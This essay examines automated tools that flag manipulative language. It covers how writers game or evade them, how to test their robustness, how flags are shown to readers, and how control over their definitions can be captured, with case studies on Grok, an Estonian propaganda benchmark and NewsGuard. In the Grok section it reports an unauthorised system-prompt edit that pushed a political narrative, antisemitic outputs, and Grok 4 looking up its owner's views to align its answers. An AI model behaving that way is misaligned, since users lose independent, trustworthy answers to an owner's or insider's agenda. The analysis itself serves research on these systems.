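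Writers also have ordinary reasons to change the wording a tool flags. A reporter who learns that a tool flags exaggeration might go back to the county report and replace "collapse" with the actual figures, which removes the flag and makes the article fairer. Another reporter, perhaps believing that tone was the only problem, might avoid the flag by stating an unsupported claim more calmly, which doesn't make the article fairer.

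Companies appear to have changed their wording to suit machine readers. In *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) studied corporate filings, using machine downloads and ownership by AI-equipped investors to estimate machine readership. They attribute a fall in measured negative sentiment to the growth of that readership, and support this with evidence from two events, a 2011 publication on measuring tone in financial text and the release of the language model BERT in 2018. Firms with more to gain, such as those needing outside finance, adapted more. Publishers could similarly adapt their text to a manipulation-labelling scheme they cared about, although the study measured negative sentiment rather than manipulation.

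Writing tools can change the signs of manipulation in a text even when the writer has never heard of the flagging scheme. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), people's own revisions typically changed the amount of emotional wording in an essay by under 5%, while language models revising the same essays increased positive wording by 37% to 54%. An honest writer who asks a chatbot to polish a draft could therefore get an undeserved flag for glittering generalities.

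All this makes old training data less useful. Jose and colleagues found that, in articles without propaganda, the models used most techniques less than human writers did, except for appeal to fear and flag-waving. As more news is machine-written, a classifier trained on human news will therefore be applied to text with a different mix of techniques.

How fast a classifier's performance falls over time depends on the task. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) tracked a classifier that predicted engagement with forum questions rather than manipulation. Without retraining, its AUC fell over 52 weeks from about 0.76 to below 0.45, which is worse than guessing. Retraining every quarter largely prevented the decline. Signs of manipulation may change more slowly than forum topics, but a vendor that trained its model years ago should show that it still works.

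### Publishing or hiding the definitions

The obvious argument for secrecy is that writers can't adapt to rules they don't know. But they can guess the rules from what gets flagged, and their guesses may be wrong. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, modelled this with loan applicants who change their applications to suit a bank's classifier. They define the cost of secrecy as:

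price of opacity = error rate when applicants guess the rule − error rate when they know it

If the bank's error rate is 12% with a published rule and 17% with a secret one, the price of opacity is 5 percentage points. This gap can be large even when applicants guess the rule almost correctly. Applicants change their applications just enough to pass, so many end up close to the boundary, where a small mistake about the rule changes the outcome. Some qualified applicants who would have passed under a published rule are rejected. In an experiment with real loan data, secrecy did the most harm to people with few social connections, who had fewer examples to learn from.

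Secrecy can also help. The model assumes a classifier designed to withstand applicants who know its rule, and few flagging models have been designed that way. *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2020) also identifies conditions in which openness benefits the firm running an algorithm, but neither model deals with prose.

In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, Cofone and Strandburg (2019) give a more practical way to decide. Disclosure causes harmful gaming only if the signs are loosely tied to what the decision-maker wants to know, people can easily change them, and the changes lead to wrong decisions. Cofone and Strandburg argue that this combination is rarer than companies and governments suggest.

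Flagging models do poorly on the first two tests because wording only loosely indicates manipulation and is very easy to change. The third test distinguishes between the two Harwick reporters, since correcting the figures leads to the right verdict and restating the false claim leads to the wrong one.

On balance, the operator of a public tool should publish its definitions, with examples and known error rates, but keep its test passages private. Honest writers need the definitions to correct their work or dispute a flag, and outsiders need them to notice if an interested group has taken control of them. Keeping the definitions secret would mainly hinder casual writers from evading the tool, because professional press offices have the time and motive to learn how a popular tool behaves. The case for secrecy is stronger for an analyst's private tool, since its flags don't appear beside anyone's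 name.

### Who is left with the flags

Suppose a group of practised writers and a group of unpractised writers each produce 1,000 texts, 100 of them manipulative. A tool catches 80% of the unpractised writers' manipulative texts and wrongly flags 5% of their fair ones. The practised writers have learned the scheme, so the tool catches only 40% of their manipulative texts and wrongly flags 1% of their fair ones.

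| | Practised writers | Unpractised writers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Manipulative texts | 100 | 100 |
| Correct flags | 40 | 80 |
| False alarms | 9 | 45 |
| All flags | 49 | 125 |

Readers who counted flags would conclude that the unpractised writers were more than twice as manipulative, although the two groups are equally manipulative. If one party employs more professional writers, the flag counts will also appear to show a political difference. Lowering the threshold to catch the practised writers would wrongly flag even more of everyone else's writing.

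Hu, Immorlica and Wortman Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, found the same pattern in a mathematical model of admissions and lending. When one group can adapt more easily, the classifier that is best for its owner wrongly accepts some of that group and wrongly rejects qualified members of the other. Helping the disadvantaged group to adapt can reduce these errors, but in some cases the owner responds with a rule that leaves both groups worse off. Free warnings for writers are therefore worth offering, but the operator should check who gets flagged afterwards, particularly if the operator also changes the threshold.

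### Measuring robustness

A robustness test compares a tool's verdicts on manipulative passages before and after someone rewrites them in a different style. The tester should include passages that the tool originally missed. If the test contains only passages the tool originally flagged, some flags will disappear simply because the tool's verdicts vary between runs, and the tool will look easier to evade than it is.

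Several people who haven't seen the verdicts should check whether the versions in each pair state and imply the same things, and the tester should discard pairs that don't. One checker isn't enough because readers can interpret the same text differently. In *How Ethos and Pathos Appeals Resonate in Reader Interpretations of Social Media*, Gajewska, Budzynska and colleagues (2026) found that readers' interpretations diverged from the original sentences in 30% of cases and varied more for rhetorically charged text.

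Persuaficial doesn't measure whether the rewritten text still affects readers. To measure this, the tester randomly assigns readers to the original, the rewritten version or a fair text with the same facts, and records their beliefs before and after reading. The fair text shows how far the facts alone move people. If the original moves beliefs 6 points further than the fair text and the rewritten version moves them 5 points further, most of the effect has survived, and a tool that doesn't flag the rewritten version has missed manipulation. If the rewritten version moves beliefs no further than the fair text, the tool may be right not to flag it.

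Measuring changes in readers' beliefs is expensive. If belief changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, the tester needs about 800 readers per version to estimate the difference between two versions to within 2 points. Measuring the effect across a set of passages is more realistic than measuring it for each one. *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (2025) describes a cheaper design, in which people rate how convincing they find fallacious arguments after their emotional framing is changed. Those ratings are useful for screening, but a reader can find an argument convincing without changing a belief. The topics should be harmless or invented, and the tester should tell participants afterwards which texts were misleading.

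If a tool catches 150 of 200 manipulative passages before rewriting and 110 afterwards, its recall has fallen from 75% to 55%. If rewriting removed 50 flags and added 10, the 95% margin of error on that 20-point fall is about 7 points. The report should give the false-positive rate alongside the fall in recall and break both figures down by technique.

The tester should rewrite fair passages too. In Persuaficial, humans wrote all the non-persuasive texts and models wrote the generated persuasive ones, so a detector could have scored well on the open-ended texts by reacting to machine prose rather than to persuasion. The tester can publish the results but keep the rewritten passages private, so that the test doesn't become a guide to evasion.

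**Repetition over time.** A single collection of texts can't show whether a model becomes less accurate over time, however the tester divides it. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) gives this warning about security tools. The training texts also have to be older than the test texts, so that the model doesn't learn from later material. *Misinformation Span Detection in Videos via Audio Transcripts* (2026) uses two suitable designs for false claims. One trains the model on a moving six-month window, the other keeps adding new months to the training data, and both test the model on later material.

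A tester could run a flagging model on the same private set every quarter, alongside newly labelled passages. If recall falls on both sets, the tool or its underlying model has probably changed. If it falls only on the new passages, writers have probably changed how they write, or the new passages are harder. The original judges could also relabel a mixed sample of old and new passages, which would help rule out a change in their standards.

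## Choosing what readers see when text is flagged

Error rates describe how often a tool is wrong, but the harm from each error depends on how the tool's output is used. Suppose a tool wrongly flags the Harwick flood warning as an appeal to fear. If the flag is a faint underline, most people on Mill Street will still read the warning and leave. If a social network uses the same flag to rank the warning lower, some residents may never see it.

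### Six responses to a flag

The table lists the main responses from the weakest to the strongest.

| Response | Cost of a wrong flag | Can the reader notice the mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to the writer before publication | The writer loses a minute or weakens a fair sentence | No, because the reader sees only the final text |
| Question to the reader | A distraction, and perhaps needless doubt | Usually, if the reader can answer the question |
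| Highlight on a passage | Doubt about the passage and its writer | Often, but checking may require outside facts |
| Warning label on the whole text | Doubt about everything in it, and fewer shares | Less easily, unless the label identifies a passage |
| Lower ranking | Fewer people see a fair text | Almost never |
| Removal | Nobody sees it | No, unless the platform leaves a notice |

Even a flag that only advises the writer can do harm. A council press officer who sees one might cut "People who stay may drown" from a warning, and residents would never know that the warning had been stronger. But writers usually know the facts behind their own sentences, so they are well placed to reject bad advice.

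Platforms can also slow sharing without hiding anything. *Informative Integrity Frictions in Social Networks* (Garcia-Pueyo, Guthrie and colleagues, 2022) describes a Facebook prompt that gives users information about a post and asks them to confirm that they want to share it. The benefits it reports concern harmful content in general, not manipulation specifically. A user who thinks the prompt is mistaken can still read the post and share it.

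### Questions and tentative wording

*FallacyCheck* (Kronhardt, Zilt and colleagues, 2025) describes a browser extension that looks for fallacies in news articles and shows a question beside each passage it flags. The question is meant to avoid suggesting an answer. For the last sentence of the Harwick item, it might be "What else could the council do about the library?" A reader who knows that the law leaves no other option can answer it and move on.

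Sixteen high-school students tried the extension. They found it easy to use and said the questions helped them think critically. Most said they would not have asked such questions without it. These are the students' impressions, and showing that the extension improved their judgment of articles would require a larger test with a comparison group.

Skeptik, another browser extension, underlines the passage and names the fallacy, but words each flag as a possibility: "This may be an example of..." Each flag comes with three layers of help, according to Arizona State University's *When facts aren't enough*. One explains why the reasoning may mislead, another gives evidence and counterarguments, and the last prepares readers for similar arguments elsewhere.

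Fan, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Skeptik*, asked 50 people to read case studies and rate the extension from 1 to 5. Fallacy detection scored 4.14 on average, and questions about the language model, including how far people trusted its results, scored 3.74. The survey measured satisfaction. It didn't test whether readers could tell good flags from bad ones or compare the tentative wording with a firmer one. Since every flag opens with the same phrase, readers can't tell from the wording which flags are the weakest.

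One published case study contains flags that look wrong. It covers an Economist article on changes to the Iowa caucuses, the local meetings where party members choose candidates. Skeptik marked a sentence about extreme cold and a forecast blizzard as a hasty generalisation, but the sentence draws no general conclusion. It also marked the account of a failed app that delayed the 2020 results as a red herring, but the failure is plainly relevant to an article about why the caucuses are changing. Fan and colleagues present both flags as successful detections.

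They also showed the case studies to five experts. One, who studies Chinese propaganda, admitted to knowing little about misinformation on the Iowa caucuses. If misinformation specialists can't easily check a flag outside their own subject, ordinary readers will often have to trust it without checking.

### Highlights, gauges and scores

The most direct comparison of displays is *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2026). The researchers studied biased wording, which overlaps with manipulation but isn't the same thing. They randomly assigned 214 Americans to one of six displays or to none. Participants read nine short statements about Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter with their display, then six about abortion without it. In the second part, they clicked on the words they thought were biased, and the researchers compared their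 choices with those of three trained annotators.

| Display | F1 on new statements | Effect on how biased statements seemed |
|---|---:|---|
| None | 0.43 | Comparison group |
| Biased words highlighted | 0.51 | More biased |
| Gauge marked low, medium and high | 0.53 | No clear effect |
| Plain bar | 0.43 | Less biased |
| Publisher's politics | 0.45 | No clear effect |
| Positive and negative tone | 0.47 | No clear effect |
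| Trust score | 0.49 | No clear effect |

Highlights helped people identify biased words. People who had seen them found 37% of the biased words (recall), compared with 25% for people who had seen no display, and 82% of the words they marked were biased (precision), compared with 77%. The gauge raised recall by a similar amount but left precision almost unchanged, so it may mainly have led people to mark more words.

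The bar and the gauge showed the same percentage of biased words. The researchers classed anything above 30% as high, but a bar one-third full looks low. This may be why statements seemed less biased with the bar than with no display. A tool that shows only the percentage of flagged sentences could mislead readers the same way, even if every flag is correct.

These results need to be replicated. Each group had about 30 people, and the gains in F1 for highlights and the gauge had p-values of 0.040 and 0.031. With six displays to compare, a standard correction would require a p-value below about 0.008, which neither gain meets. The benefit may also fade, since the researchers tested people only minutes after they had seen the displays. *Effective Yet Ephemeral Propaganda Defense* (2025), also about a tool for teaching readers to recognise propaganda, argues that a single session isn't enough.

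**Emotional wording.** Readers may need most help with emotional texts. *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* used language models to write 800 emotional versions of 200 fallacious arguments, by adding a story or an image or by swapping in loaded words. Three people labeled each argument with one of five fallacies or "none". Their F1 score fell from 0.563 on the originals to about 0.48 on the emotional versions, a relative drop of 14.5%. The share of arguments they called fallacious fell from about 91% to 86%.

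People did worst when they reported feeling fear (F1 0.28) or sadness (0.34), and best when they reported enjoyment (0.53). Emotion may have caused the errors, but people who missed a fallacy may also have been more likely to feel the fear the argument was meant to cause. Every argument was meant to be fallacious, so the study can't show whether emotion made people worse at telling good arguments from bad ones or just less suspicious of all of them. The emotional versions were only 0.04 standard deviations more convincing.

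In the study by Hinterreiter and colleagues, statements that seemed emotional also tended to seem biased (a correlation of 0.71). So readers seem to notice emotional wording without much help, but can miss the faulty reasoning behind it. For the last sentence of the Harwick item, a highlight explaining that the council has other options would probably be more useful than one pointing out that the sentence is alarming.

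### Warning labels and sharing

*What's in a Label?* (Jose, Geeng and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that flags change what people intend to do. It reports a randomised trial with 1,187 participants that added indicators to social media posts that used propaganda techniques. *Transformer-Based Detection of Propaganda Techniques in a Low-Resource Language* (Rizgelienė, Zaranka and colleagues, 2026) describes the treatment as a propaganda label plus highlighting of the techniques. Participants were 2.4 times less likely to say they would share the posts with indicators, and their answers also depended on political affiliation.

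The practical effect depends on how often people would have shared the posts anyway. In a separate study, *Digital Nudges Using Emotion Regulation to Reduce Online Disinformation Sharing* (2025), participants said they would share about 7% of posts about conflict between the sexes and 15% of those about conflict between generations. At those rates, a 2.4-fold reduction would prevent roughly 4 intended shares per 100 decisions for posts about the sexes and 9 for posts about generations.

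Highlights alone may not discourage sharing. In the study by Hinterreiter and colleagues, people who saw highlighted words were about as willing to share as those who saw no display, averaging −1.63 and −1.67 on a scale from −3 to 3. The groups were too small to rule out a moderate effect, but the explicit word "propaganda" may explain much of the larger trial's result. If so, the word would also cause much of the harm when a flag is wrong.

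To measure that damage, researchers have to put warnings on honest posts too. In *Flagging Emotional Manipulation*, Jamieson, Hara and Akiyama (2025) showed 945 Americans true and false health posts with several kinds of warning about manipulative content. Reactions differed by type of warning.

Other research tests labels for misinformation or AI-made content, not manipulation. It includes several null results:

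- *Effects of Automated Misinformation Warning Labels* (2024) found that labels reduced people's intention to comment but not their intention to like a post. When the label's stated reason was how the post had spread, people were more willing to share it than when the label gave another reason or none.
- *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) summarises work by Wittenberg and colleagues, in which labels identifying content as AI-made had little effect on intentions to engage with it. Labels warning that a post might mislead were better at discouraging sharing.
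- *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) likewise found limited effects beyond the one in its title.
- In *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025), more detailed labels on AI-made images seemed more transparent but didn't change engagement.

Nearly all of these studies measured what people said they would do, which can differ from what they actually do. Evidence on behaviour comes from Facebook, which began labelling some government-run pages as "state-controlled media" in June 2020. *Countering State-Controlled Media Propaganda Through Labeling* combined two online experiments with data from the platform, and The Jerusalem Post's *Labeling Facebook accounts as state media results in reduced engagement* reports that actual shares fell by 34% and likes by 46%. Those labels identified who ran a page, which is easier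 to establish than whether a sentence is manipulative, so a label for a manipulation technique might have a smaller effect.

### Wrong flags and unflagged text

Readers will probably accept some wrong flags, as the annotators in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* deferred to a model's suggestions. But those annotators had a labelling job to finish, and news readers may be more sceptical or less attentive.

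*Iffy-Or-Not* examines more closely how people use flags, but with only 18 participants, most of them well educated. The extension listed its model's accuracy at identifying fallacies as 84%. Thirteen participants were sceptical of it, and some noticed doubtful statements that it had failed to highlight. Participants also searched for information about 4.1 times per task with the extension, compared with 2.9 without it. These results are encouraging, but the researchers had asked participants to find and comment on dubious claims, which made them unusually careful readers.

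Three participants said they had dismissed a statement as false because it contained a fallacy, which is a mistake even when the flag is right.

Few participants opened the extension's explanations. Many had already learned the fallacies during the introduction, and some found the explanations too technical or too obvious. An explanation can help a reader catch an error only if it contains something to check. "This uses emotional language" gives the reader nothing to check, but if the explanation is "The article says scores collapsed, but the county report found a slight fall in two of five districts", the reader can open the report. The tool should show this kind of explanation next to the flag, since many readers won't click to find it.

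One participant worried that people would assume everything outside the highlights was accurate. *Look who's watching* (2021) cites earlier research in which people put more trust in unlabelled information, even when it was false. If a tool highlighted the Harwick flood warning but not the water company's misleading notice, readers who relied on the highlights would doubt the warning and trust the notice. A line saying that the tool hasn't checked unflagged text might help, but the operator should test whether readers take notice of it.

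Readers' politics may also affect which errors they catch. In the study by Hinterreiter and colleagues, both liberals and conservatives were worse at telling biased words from fair ones in statements that matched their own views. Readers may therefore reject flags on their own side's writing and accept wrong flags on the other side's. An operator who corrects the tool mainly in response to complaints would then make it less likely to flag writing from whichever side has more users.

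An operator can directly measure how much readers defer to flags by deliberately making some flags wrong. It randomly assigns readers to articles with no flags, only correct flags, or a mix of correct and wrong flags, then asks everyone to rate the same fair and misleading sentences. If 20% of readers call a fair sentence manipulative when it has no flag and 45% do when it is wrongly flagged, the flag has misled an additional 25% of readers. With 400 readers in each group, the margin of error on that difference is about 6 percentage points.

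The same experiment can test the other risks. Readers can rate misleading sentences that the tool missed, to show whether flags elsewhere make those sentences seem more credible. Giving explanations to half the readers tests whether explanations help people reject wrong flags or make those flags more believable. The operator should plant equal numbers of errors against each political side and tell participants about them afterwards.

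### Ranking and removing posts

A hypothetical platform receives one million posts a day, 50,000 of them manipulative. Its model flags 80% of the manipulative posts and 4% of the others. The 4% is roughly the rate for the model behind *Iffy-Or-Not*, which apparently flagged 4 of 99 harmless statements in its makers' test. Those statements were scientific facts, so the rate on ordinary posts could be much higher.

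The model correctly flags 40,000 posts a day and wrongly flags 38,000. Suppose each post would normally get 200 views. The platform could offer optional highlights, which 1% of readers turn on, or halve the views of every flagged post.

| | Optional highlights | Lower ranking |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fair posts wrongly flagged | 38,000 | 38,000 |
| Views of fair posts with a wrong highlight | 76,000 | 0 |
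| Views taken from fair posts | 0 | 3.8 million |
| Views taken from manipulative posts | 0 | 4 million |

People who see a wrong highlight can still read the post and disagree. Lower ranking takes almost as many views from fair posts as from manipulative ones, and readers don't know what they missed. Writers may not find out either, because views rise and fall for many reasons. A local newspaper that publishes ten fair posts a day would have about three posts a week wrongly ranked lower, or more if it covers floods and crime.

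Human review would catch many of these errors, but it is expensive at this scale. At two minutes per post, checking all 78,000 flags would take 2,600 hours, or 325 eight-hour shifts, every day. Limiting wrong demotions to 1,000 a day without review would require a false-positive rate of about 0.1%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low, a tester would have to run about 3,000 fair posts through the model without a false alarm.

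The number of techniques a model finds in a post may also be a poor guide to how heavily a platform should penalise it, because detecting tactics did not help predict belief change in the PUPPET conversations. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) found that some manipulative cues in chatbots' replies correlated significantly with belief change, but the pattern was mixed.

Removing flagged text has all the problems of ranking it lower, and people disagree about removal even when they agree on the facts. Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023) studied misinformation, where Democrats and Republicans may disagree about what is false, how much false content platforms should remove, and whether to leave up content that helps their own party. Their survey experiment controlled for the first disagreement to study the other two. With manipulation, people would also disagree about whether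 the label fits.

A flag for a rhetorical technique is therefore a poor reason to remove a post, and by itself a weak reason to rank one lower. A platform that still wants to use flags in ranking should set a much higher threshold than it uses for highlights and have people review posts that are about to reach a large audience. It should exempt emergency warnings. It should also leave a random 1% of flagged posts at their normal rank, about 780 a day in this example. Comparing these with the demoted posts would show how much demotion affects what people read and share, and independent judges could use the same sample to estimate how many demotions were mistakes.

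## Who controls the definitions, and how control can be captured

When a platform ranks posts by a tool's flags, whoever sets the tool's definitions gains some of the platform's power over what people read. Suppose the Harwick council pays for a flagging model on the town's news site, which also covers the council's decision to close the library. By influencing the model's definitions, the council could get gentler treatment without removing any articles.

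### Seven points of control

Flags depend on seven settings, and different parties often control them. The third column gives a change to each setting that would benefit the council or, for the underlying model, the company that makes it.

| Point of control | Usual holder | Self-serving change | Could outsiders tell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label scheme | The vendor, often using a list written by researchers | Add a label for "undermining trust in public services" | Yes, if the vendor publishes the scheme |
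| Training labels | The annotators and whoever instructs them | Recruit annotators from the council's press office | Not from the finished model |
| Underlying model | An AI company | Train the model to go easy on articles that praise the company | Only by testing it |
| Instructions | The vendor or the site | Exempt official statements from flags | Only if the published instructions are the ones in use |
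| Threshold | The vendor or the site | Require a score of 80% to flag the council and 50% to flag its critics | Rarely |
| Display | The site or platform | Show flags on residents' letters but not on council notices | Partly, because readers see only the flags that remain |
| Appeal | The vendor or the site | Answer the council's complaints in an hour and residents' in a month | Only if someone publishes the decisions |

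Several of these changes can also be made for legitimate reasons. An exemption for official statements would keep the honest flood warning from being wrongly flagged, but it would also cover the water company's misleading notice if the company counted as official. The rule is worded the same way in both cases, so outsiders have to look at how the operator uses it.

The label scheme probably attracts the most argument because it is the easiest part to read. That also makes it a poor place to hide a favour. A narrow exemption in the instructions is much harder to find. Suppose it affects one sentence in 500. The chance that a random sample of 500 sentences contains none of them is:

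(499 / 500)^500 = 0.37

So more than a third of such tests would miss the exemption, and a tester who found one or two odd verdicts would probably take them for ordinary errors. Someone who already suspected the council could find the problem in an afternoon by checking 200 of its notices.

### Capture and drift

A flagging model is captured when a group or person controls its definitions or settings and uses them to serve their own ends rather than those of the model's readers. A state, an owner, an advertiser or a political campaign could do this, even without access to the software. For example, a tool might wrongly flag 100 fair posts from each of two political parties. Party A's volunteers appeal against all 100 of their flags, while party B's supporters appeal against only 20. The operator reviews every appeal honestly and withdraws all 120 flags. Although each correction was right,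 party A now has no wrong flags and party B still has 80.

Drift is a change in verdicts that nobody chose. For example, when an AI company updates its model, a vendor's tool may start to flag different sentences even though the vendor's definitions haven't changed. If an update happens to make the verdicts more favorable to the tool's owner, and the owner notices and leaves the tool that way, drift has become capture even though nobody changed a setting.

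The pattern of changed verdicts can show that a change favoured one side, but not whether anyone intended it. To establish intent, an investigator needs records of who changed what, when and why. The history of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, shows how much those records matter.

### Changes to Grok's instructions

People on the social network X can ask about a post by tagging Grok in a reply, and some do this to check whether the post is true, though it is unclear how many. Grok is a general-purpose chatbot, not a flagging model, but its operator has the same controls as the operator of a flagging model.

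In February 2025, Grok briefly censored sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The AI news site The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation, and gave the same explanation for a second incident in May.

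The May change came in the early hours of the 14th, and Grok began posting about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said in a statement, reproduced by the news site IT-Online, that someone had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Engadget reports that whoever made the edit bypassed the company's review process. xAI promised to publish its prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, add checks on employees' edits, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

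If xAI's account is right, an insider took control of Grok's instructions against the company's wishes. People noticed quickly because Grok raised the subject in unrelated conversations. An instruction that made it slightly more sceptical of one politician's critics might have stayed in place for months.

xAI itself made the July changes to Grok. Musk had accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it, and by 6 July xAI had instructed it to give "politically incorrect" answers. The Decoder describes tests in which The New York Times put the same political questions to different versions of Grok. After the instructions changed, Grok answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents since 2016. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved its answers to the right on more than half the questions, mainly those about government and the economy. Grok still leaned left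 on abortion and discrimination, so the instructions did not give Musk complete control.

Grok's answers did shift, but the test covered political opinions, not verdicts on particular posts. The persona experiments on harmful content make it likely that such instructions would also change what a model flags.

It is harder to tell whether the July changes were capture. Musk may have believed that he was removing a left-wing bias, and audits of other models have found answers closer to Democrats' than to Republicans'. But a developer who wanted to correct a bias would normally start by measuring errors on both sides. Musk objected to what Grok was saying, and its instructions then changed in the direction he preferred. I think that is closer to capture than to correction, though I would reconsider if a published test showed fewer errors after the changes.

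The cause of Grok's antisemitic posts of 8 July is less clear. Musk said the next day that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", according to the fact-checking site PolitiFact. xAI later said that outdated code outside the language model had made Grok susceptible to extremist posts on X for 16 hours. If that is right, someone who read only the prompt could have missed the fault.

Grok 4, released the same month, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering a contentious question. In one case its written reasoning included a search for his views on US immigration. But The Decoder notes that its published prompt did not mention consulting him and included an instruction to seek sources representing all sides. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, quotes xAI's explanation that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, so it searched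 for what xAI or Musk had said to align itself with the company. xAI then added an instruction for Grok to base its responses on independent analysis.

This looks like drift, since apparently nobody had asked for answers that followed the owner's views, but it served the owner's interests as well as a deliberate instruction would have. Outsiders could see the July edits and the later repair in the published prompt, but they found the search for Musk's views only by watching what the system did.

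### The Estonian propaganda benchmark

Control over a test can matter as much as control over a tool, because buyers use test results to choose the model a tool runs on. In June 2026 the government-sponsored Institute of the Estonian Language released a benchmark that ranks language models on their resistance to Russian propaganda. Estonia was under Soviet rule until 1991, and Ars Technica's *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026) describes many Estonians as particularly alert to false narratives from Russia. The institute and Propastop, a volunteer group that tracks disinformation, chose 14 narratives for the test.

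The institute put 75 questions, some neutral, some biased and some manipulative, to 60 models in three languages. The models had no web search, so the test measured only what they could recognise and reject unaided. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored each answer from 1 to 5, with 1 for answers that repeated Russian talking points, and Propastop's experts validated its scoring. According to The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?*, Anthropic's own models took the top places. Claude Fable 5 came first with 95.2, ahead of Claude Opus 4.7, and models from Nvidia and Alibaba followed. Models from the French company Mistral finished in the bottom third.

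The judge, Claude Opus 4.5, is from the same family as the winners, which is an obvious weakness. It might reward answers that resemble its own in style, or overlook errors that it would also make. Even a small bonus would matter. If the institute's overall score simply converts the 1-to-5 range to 0 to 100, an extra 0.2 points per answer would raise a model's total by five points.

None of this shows that the ranking is wrong, and Anthropic's models may be the best at this task. The high places for Nvidia and Alibaba suggest that the judge did not give high scores only to related models. In the panels that Hossain and colleagues tested, errors overlapped about as much between models from different providers as between models from the same one. The Decoder also points out that a separate study by NewsGuard, a company that rates news outlets, found a misinformation rate of 36.67% for Mistral.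 That finding supports the bottom of the ranking but provides no evidence about the top. The accounts of the benchmark contain no evidence that Anthropic influenced the questions or the scores.

Propastop helped to choose the narratives and then checked the judge that scored them. If it had treated a defensible criticism of NATO as a Russian talking point, its experts would probably have approved a judge that did the same.

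The choice of narratives also limits what the ranking measures. According to Ars Technica, the test concerns "positions on topics that the Russian Federation uses in its strategic narratives". A model could repeat every talking point of the US, Chinese or Estonian government without lowering its score. The focus on Russia is reasonable for a country worried about Russia, provided buyers don't read the score as a measure of resistance to propaganda in general. The benchmark also didn't test flagging. A model that rejects a false narrative when asked about it may still miss it in a news article, or flag a journalist for quoting it.

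The Institute of the Estonian Language's *Keelemudelite mõõdupuu*, the home page of its leaderboard, describes the rankings as independent and links to open files of scores and benchmark descriptions. If the models' answers were also available, outsiders could settle whether the judge favors models from its own family at fairly low cost, by having models from two other companies rescore the answers and having people score a few hundred without knowing which model wrote each one. If the Claude models kept their lead with every judge, the family connection would no longer matter much. The ranking has commercial value, since Mistral was negotiating a €3 billion funding round when it appeared.

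### NewsGuard and the US government

The longest public fight over who may judge news sources is about NewsGuard, a company that uses journalists rather than a language model. They rate outlets from 0 to 100 on nine criteria, such as whether a site corrects errors and separates news from opinion (The Washington Times, 2026). NewsGuard sells the ratings to readers and to companies that want to keep their advertisements away from unreliable sites. Its criteria are in effect a label scheme, which its journalists apply as a model does in a flagging tool.

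In a November 2024 letter to technology companies, Brendan Carr, then a member of the Federal Communications Commission and later its chair, accused NewsGuard of belonging to a "censorship cartel". NewsGuard (2024) replied that Carr had relied on false reports from outlets such as Newsmax, a conservative broadcaster that NewsGuard scored 20 out of 100. It described its criteria as apolitical and open to inspection, and said it did not block speech.

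The same month, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, wrote that NewsGuard had "led collusive ad-boycotts" to censor conservative and independent media. In May 2025, with Ferguson as chairman, the FTC demanded NewsGuard's records on its ratings, methods, customers and finances going back to 2018. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* covers later developments in the case.

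A second measure affected NewsGuard's business more directly. In September 2025 the FTC approved a merger between two advertising groups, Omnicom and Interpublic, on a condition that effectively barred the merged company from using NewsGuard's ratings. The condition was not in the first draft, according to *A First Amendment Win*, a critical account by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. Newsmax had filed a 14-page comment asking the FTC to cover NewsGuard.

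NewsGuard sued in February 2026. In *Why We’ve Just Sued the Government*, its two chief executives, Brill and Crovitz (2026), accused the FTC of using a supposed competition inquiry to punish journalism it disliked. As evidence of NewsGuard's neutrality, they said that Fox News scored higher than MSNBC and the Daily Caller higher than the Daily Kos. Those examples rule out the crudest kind of bias, but NewsGuard chose them. A better test would have independent judges apply the nine criteria to outlets from both sides without seeing NewsGuard's scores, then check whether the ratings were similar.

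The FTC also has substantive arguments. Ferguson wrote in *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* that NewsGuard was one of many recipients in an inquiry into whether advertisers and agencies had agreed to withhold money from certain publishers. He argued that the demand wasn't retaliatory because recipients that had not engaged in the same speech got demands too. He added that FTC staff had met with NewsGuard at least ten times and narrowed the request, that only a court could enforce it, and that NewsGuard had not claimed to have changed its journalism in response. By then, NewsGuard had handed over 41,183 pages. It put its legal costs at more than 28% of its revenue from the advertising services under investigation, which Ferguson considered a normal burden of such inquiries.

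This order also shows how an appeal can go wrong when the person deciding it is judging his own statements. NewsGuard's complaint rested partly on statements by Ferguson, who also wrote the decision that found them innocent.

In April 2026 the FTC reached settlements with three more advertising groups, WPP, Publicis and Dentsu. It alleged that the big agencies had agreed on a common "brand safety floor", below which a website risked losing advertising. The FTC said firms like NewsGuard used the misinformation category to cut funding for disfavoured political views. A federal court approved the orders. The FTC later reached a similar settlement with Havas and announced that all of the "Big Six" agencies were now under such orders. Because the agencies settled, no trial tested the allegations.

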